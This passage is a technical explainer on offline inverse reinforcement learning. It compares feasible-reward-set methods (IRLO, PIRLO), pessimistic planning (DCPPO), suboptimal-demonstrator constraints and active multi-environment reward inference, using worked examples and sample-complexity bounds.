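$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal{R}\subseteq\mathcal{R}^{\cup}.$$

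Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest such sets that anyone could learn from the data.

### What the sets imply about one unseen action

Take a two-step version of state B. The expert always stops, which leads to a resting state, and the demonstrations contain no leaps. A candidate reward gives 1 for stopping and $x$ for leaping. It makes the resting state worth 0, and the other states where a leap might land are worth between −2 (a ditch) and 2 (a meadow). The candidate explains the expert only if

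$$1 + 0 \;\ge\; x + V(\text{landing place}).$$

If leaping leads to the meadow, $x$ can be at most −1. If it leads to the ditch, $x$ can be as high as 3. A reward of −1 or less is therefore in the sub-feasible set, and a reward above 3 is outside the super-feasible set. The data are not enough to determine whether a reward in between is feasible.

The reward for an unseen action has no lower limit. A reward of −100 for leaping is as feasible as −1, so a pessimistic guess can never conflict with this kind of data. The sub-feasible set always includes the reward that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to everything else.

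The example also shows the limits of expert data alone. The unseen action might lead to a state at least as good as the one the expert reaches. To be certain that a reward is feasible, the learner must therefore give the unseen action no more immediate reward than the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for every state the expert visits and call it "a bitter lesson", because it makes reward inference resemble behaviour cloning. This requirement excludes any reward under which the expert gives up a larger immediate reward for a better position later.

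Diverse data can remove this restriction. If the learner can tell from the data that leaping always ends in the ditch, a reward of 2 for leaping is certain to be feasible, even though stopping earns only 1. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that such rewards exist whenever the learner knows where the other action leads and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

### IRLO and PIRLO

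The simpler algorithm, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), uses expert data and a second dataset from a policy that sometimes takes each of the expert's actions. It records which action the expert takes in each state and estimates where actions lead by counting transitions in the second dataset. It treats these estimates as exact and leaves the outcomes of unseen actions unspecified.

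Since the two sets are infinite, the practical algorithm tests whether a candidate reward belongs to each. It works backwards through the episode and computes the highest and lowest Q-values that any compatible model allows. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the test takes time proportional to $HS^2A$.

IRLO can give wrong results with finite data. Suppose a leap leads to the ditch 90% of the time and to the meadow 10% of the time. Its landing place is then worth −1.6 on average, and the true limit on $x$ is 2.6. If the data contain ten leaps, there is a 35% chance that all ten end in the ditch. IRLO would then set the limit at 3 and wrongly certify a reward of 2.8.

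PIRLO (the P is for "pessimistic") replaces the single estimate with a confidence set $\mathcal{C}$. This contains every transition model whose probabilities for each recorded action are within a certain total distance of the observed frequencies. PIRLO keeps a reward in its sub-feasible set only if the reward is feasible under all of these models, and it removes a reward from its super-feasible set only if the reward is infeasible under all of them:

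$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{R}^{\cap}_{p'}, \qquad \widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{R}^{\cup}_{p'}.$$

If the allowed distance after ten leaps is 0.5, a model can move a quarter of the probability from the ditch to the meadow, which raises the value of the landing place from −2 to −1.

| What the learner has | Certifies as feasible | Rules out |
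|---|---|---|
| No recorded leaps | x ≤ −1 | x > 3 |
| Ten leaps into the ditch, IRLO | x ≤ 3 | x > 3 |
| Ten leaps into the ditch, PIRLO | x ≤ 2 | x > 3 |
| The true dynamics | x ≤ 2.6 | x > 2.6 |

PIRLO leaves rewards between 2 and 3 undecided, and the true limit is in that range. This property is inclusion monotonicity. An algorithm has it if

$$\Pr\big(\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal{R}\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

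PIRLO has the property because, with high probability, the confidence set contains the true dynamics and the learner has identified the expert's policy correctly. An algorithm could satisfy the definition trivially by returning the empty set and the set of all rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues also require accuracy.

Testing membership in these exact sets is computationally difficult, so in practice PIRLO lets the expert's and the alternative's Q-values come from different models in the confidence set. This makes the sub-feasible set smaller and the super-feasible set larger, which preserves inclusion monotonicity.

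PIRLO's caution about unseen actions differs from Conservative Q-Learning's. To certify a reward, PIRLO assumes that an unseen action leads to the *best* possible state, so the action's immediate reward must be low. A learner that assumed the worst outcome, as Wei and colleagues' pessimistic dynamics do, would still accept a reward of 3 for leaping. Assuming bad outcomes for untried actions therefore allows reward inference to accept higher immediate rewards for them. According to Lazzati and colleagues, an earlier offline method by Zhao, Wang and Bai uses pessimism differently, trying to keep every inferred reward at or below the true one.

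### How much data the sets need

Lazzati and colleagues measure error by the distance from a reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other, in the worst case and in both directions. Apart from logarithmic factors, IRLO achieves an error of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the second dataset contains

$$\frac{H^3 Z\ln\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)+\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}}$$

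episodes. Here $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the data-collecting policy can produce, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of its rarest combination. The last term ensures that every combination appears at least once. If the rarest one occurs in one episode out of 1,000, it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The expert dataset needs only a similar term, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

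For PIRLO, the bound has an additional term,

$$\frac{H^6\ln\frac1\delta}{\rho^{E}_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big),$$

where $\rho^{E}_{\min}$ is the probability with which the data-collecting policy produces the rarest of the expert's own combinations. Doubling the episode length multiplies this term by 64. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could need less data.

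The error here is the distance to the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, not to the true feasible set. More data from the same policy will locate the two sets more precisely, but it won't close the gap between −1 and 3 if that policy never leaps.

### Checking rewards for highway driving

PIRLO can check rewards from any source. Lazzati and colleagues tested this on recordings of ten people driving in a highway simulator. They assigned each situation, described by 25 features, to one of 80 discrete states, pooled all the drivers' data to estimate the dynamics, and treated each driver in turn as the expert.

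The PIRLO driving experiment tested three hand-made rewards. A cloning reward, positive only for the driver's own actions, was in the sub-feasible set for all ten drivers. A more natural reward penalised changing lane, having a car in front and having the right lane occupied. PIRLO ruled it out for four drivers. For the other six, it was in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set, so PIRLO did not certify it. PIRLO ruled out the negative of this reward, which favours bad driving, for all ten drivers.

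PIRLO could therefore reject an absurd reward, but the only reward it could certify restated the behaviour. The four rejections of the natural reward are weak evidence about those drivers' goals, because combining many situations into 80 states made the drivers look more random, while the theory assumes a deterministic expert. Lazzati and colleagues also had to remove some transitions that their theory treats as unlikely, and PIRLO would not have certified the cloning reward without this step.

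### DCPPO: planning with a penalty after fitting the reward

Li and colleagues want a policy that is optimal under the demonstrator's reward, and this policy may be better than the one the demonstrator follows. The data are recorded choices, although the paper calls them human feedback, which usually means comparisons between two outputs. The demonstrator follows the softmax model with a discount factor $\gamma$, which may be low if the person is short-sighted. The learner instead plans for the undiscounted total reward over $H$ steps.

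The algorithm, Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization (DCPPO), has three stages:

1. At each step $h$, it fits a Q-function by maximum likelihood, which is the same loss as behaviour cloning. The softmax of this Q-function gives the estimated choice probabilities, and averaging the Q-values with those probabilities gives a value $\hat V_h(s)$.
2. It fits the reward by regressing $\hat Q_h(s,a) - \gamma\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ on the state and action, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. Since $\hat V$ is already fixed, using one recorded next state adds noise but not the double-sampling bias that GLADIUS has to correct.
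3. It plans backwards from the last step with

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \widehat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\tilde V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

limited to the range of possible returns, and picks the action with the highest result.

The penalty $\Gamma$ depends on how well the data cover the features $\phi(s,a)$ of the action:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}(\Lambda_h+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \sum_{i}\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^{\top}.$$

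If every state-action pair has its own feature and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears at that step. An action seen 99 times gets a tenth of the penalty of an unseen one.

DCPPO fixes the reward before applying the penalty, so the reward cannot absorb the penalty as it can in offline ML-IRL. Errors in the fitted Q-function can still affect the reward, because $\hat V$ averages over unseen actions too.

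Li and colleagues assume that one action has a Q-value of zero in every state, which fixes the free level there. This is more restrictive than GLADIUS's anchor, which only needs a known reward. Since they also assume rewards between 0 and 1, an action with a Q-value of zero must earn nothing and, unless $\gamma$ is zero, lead to nothing of value, like "quit" in the two-state world.

### The coverage DCPPO needs

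Li and colleagues assume that both the reward and the expected value of the next state are linear in $d$ known features. They also assume single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover the optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ but no other:

$$\Lambda_h \succeq c^{\dagger}\, n\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^{\top}\big].$$

With a separate feature for each pair, this means that every pair on the optimal policy's path appears in the $n$ recorded episodes at least $c^{\dagger}$ times as often as it would if the optimal policy had collected them. The shortfall of the final policy $\tilde\pi$ is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

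$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; c\,(1+\gamma)\,|\mathcal{A}|\,d^{3/2}H^2e^{H}\,n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(dHn/\delta)}.$$

Quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound. The bound also depends on the quality of the coverage, through the constant $c$. Suppose a person takes the best action on 90% of steps in a task where mistakes cannot be undone. Only about 0.5% of episodes would still be on the best path after 50 steps, so the penalties there would be about 14 times larger than with data from the optimal policy.

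The factor $|\mathcal{A}|e^{H}$ does not appear in the corresponding bound for learners that observe rewards, and Li and colleagues don't know whether it can be improved. It is closely connected to unseen actions because a softmax demonstrator whose Q-values are all between 0 and $H$ takes every action with a probability of at least $e^{-H}/|\mathcal{A}|$. With two actions and $H = 10$, an action could appear as rarely as about once in 22,000 visits. Compensating for a factor of $e^{10}$ in the bound would take about 485 million times as much data.

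### A good policy with an undetermined reward

If $\Gamma$ really does bound the errors, the planned value of any policy is no higher than its true value, and it falls short by at most twice the penalties along that policy's path. DCPPO chooses the policy with the highest planned value, which must be at least as high as the planned value of the optimal policy. It follows that

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\Big[\sum_{h}\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

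Only penalties on the optimal policy's path appear here. Large errors elsewhere do no harm as long as the penalties there are at least as large as the errors.

Suppose the regression estimates a reward of 0.8 for stopping, with a penalty of 0.1, and extrapolates a reward of 0.9 for leaping, with a penalty of 1. After subtracting the penalties, the learner prefers stopping. If the true reward for stopping is 0.8, this is the right choice whether leaping is worth 0 or 0.7, so the policy can be optimal even if the learner doesn't know leaping's true reward. If leaping were worth 0.95, the optimal policy would leap, the data would not cover it, and the theorem would not apply. The coverage assumption therefore excludes cases where the unseen action is best.

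The fitted reward for leaping is still 0.9, so an agent that later maximised this reward without the penalty would leap. DCPPO's reward theorem bounds the error at every state-action pair by a multiple of the square root that appears in $\Gamma$, so one could publish it alongside the reward as an error bar. For an unseen action, the bar will usually be wider than the whole range of possible rewards.

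### Demonstrators of known suboptimality

Diverse data have so far helped mainly with the dynamics. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use imperfect behaviour as evidence about the reward as well. They assume that the learner knows, for each demonstrator $k$, an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. A reward is then feasible if

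$$\max_{d} r^{\top}d - r^{\top}d_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k,$$

where $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $d$ ranges over all those possible in the environment. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but not grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if $\varepsilon_{\text{new}} < \alpha/|\mathcal{Z}|$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the newcomer spends outside it. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs. A reward of 0.01 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. Under this reward, a newcomer who spends 30% of the time elsewhere would fall short of the best policy by 0.003. If the learner knows that the newcomer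 is within 0.002 of the best policy, it can rule this reward out.

This informs the learner about the newcomer's actions, but not about actions nobody took. A reward spread equally over the enlarged set of visited pairs, with zero elsewhere, is still feasible. So is a reward that is the same for every pair. Known dynamics put an upper limit on the reward of an unvisited pair, because a very high reward there would make the demonstrators too far from optimal. This limit is much weaker in the offline neural-network version, which enforces the Bellman constraints only at recorded pairs.

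Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy they assume is bad. They also propose an optional penalty that requires a minimum loss of value for every unvisited state-action pair. This penalty, like CLARE's low rewards outside the data, is an assumption about unseen actions.

One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals and demonstrators who each knew how to use only one portal. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. This improvement came from better coverage, since the 20 demonstrators together used every portal. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent behaviour as preferred and most demonstrators ignored most portals.

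In a similar test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five.

These guarantees depend on the declared limits, which can exclude the true reward if they are too low and exclude very little if they are too high. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits on validation performance, but without recorded rewards there may be no reliable way to measure it.

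### Demonstrations under different dynamics

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) collects demonstrations from one expert in several environments that share a reward but have different dynamics. If the expert's usual route is blocked in one environment, the expert has to choose among actions it would otherwise rarely take. This is not offline reward learning, because the learner decides which environment to use next. However, a variant chooses all the environments in advance and could guide the collection of a fixed dataset.

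The theory assumes a softmax expert with known randomness, a reward linear in known features, and a finite set of environments in which the learner can compute policies. For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly the optimal policy would respond to a small change in each reward weight. If a change has no effect on the policy, the learner cannot detect it from any number of demonstrations in that environment. Such changes include those to the free term in each state and to any reward in a state the agent cannot reach.

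After trying every environment once, the algorithm repeatedly selects the one that would add the most information where the current estimate is weakest. Villin and colleagues prove that this makes the worst shortfall across the available environments fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For a new environment, the bound includes an additional error that depends on reward directions none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

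In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did with 100. It often selected mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

Another experiment used sets of ten random environments. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for training sets with uneven differences between environments.

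| Method | Worst shortfall × 100 |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial round | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial round | 13.6 |
| Rotation through the environments | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 20.0 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 24.4 |

When the demonstrations came from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy, even though transfer is a common reason for inferring a reward.

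The method can provide information about an action that nobody took. If the expert follows a softmax policy and never takes an action over many visits to a state, that is evidence that the action's value there is low. Shared features can also carry information from recorded actions to unrecorded ones. Both inferences depend on correct assumptions about the expert and the features. A state's reward remains undetermined if the state is unreachable in every available environment and its reward shares no features with those of other states.
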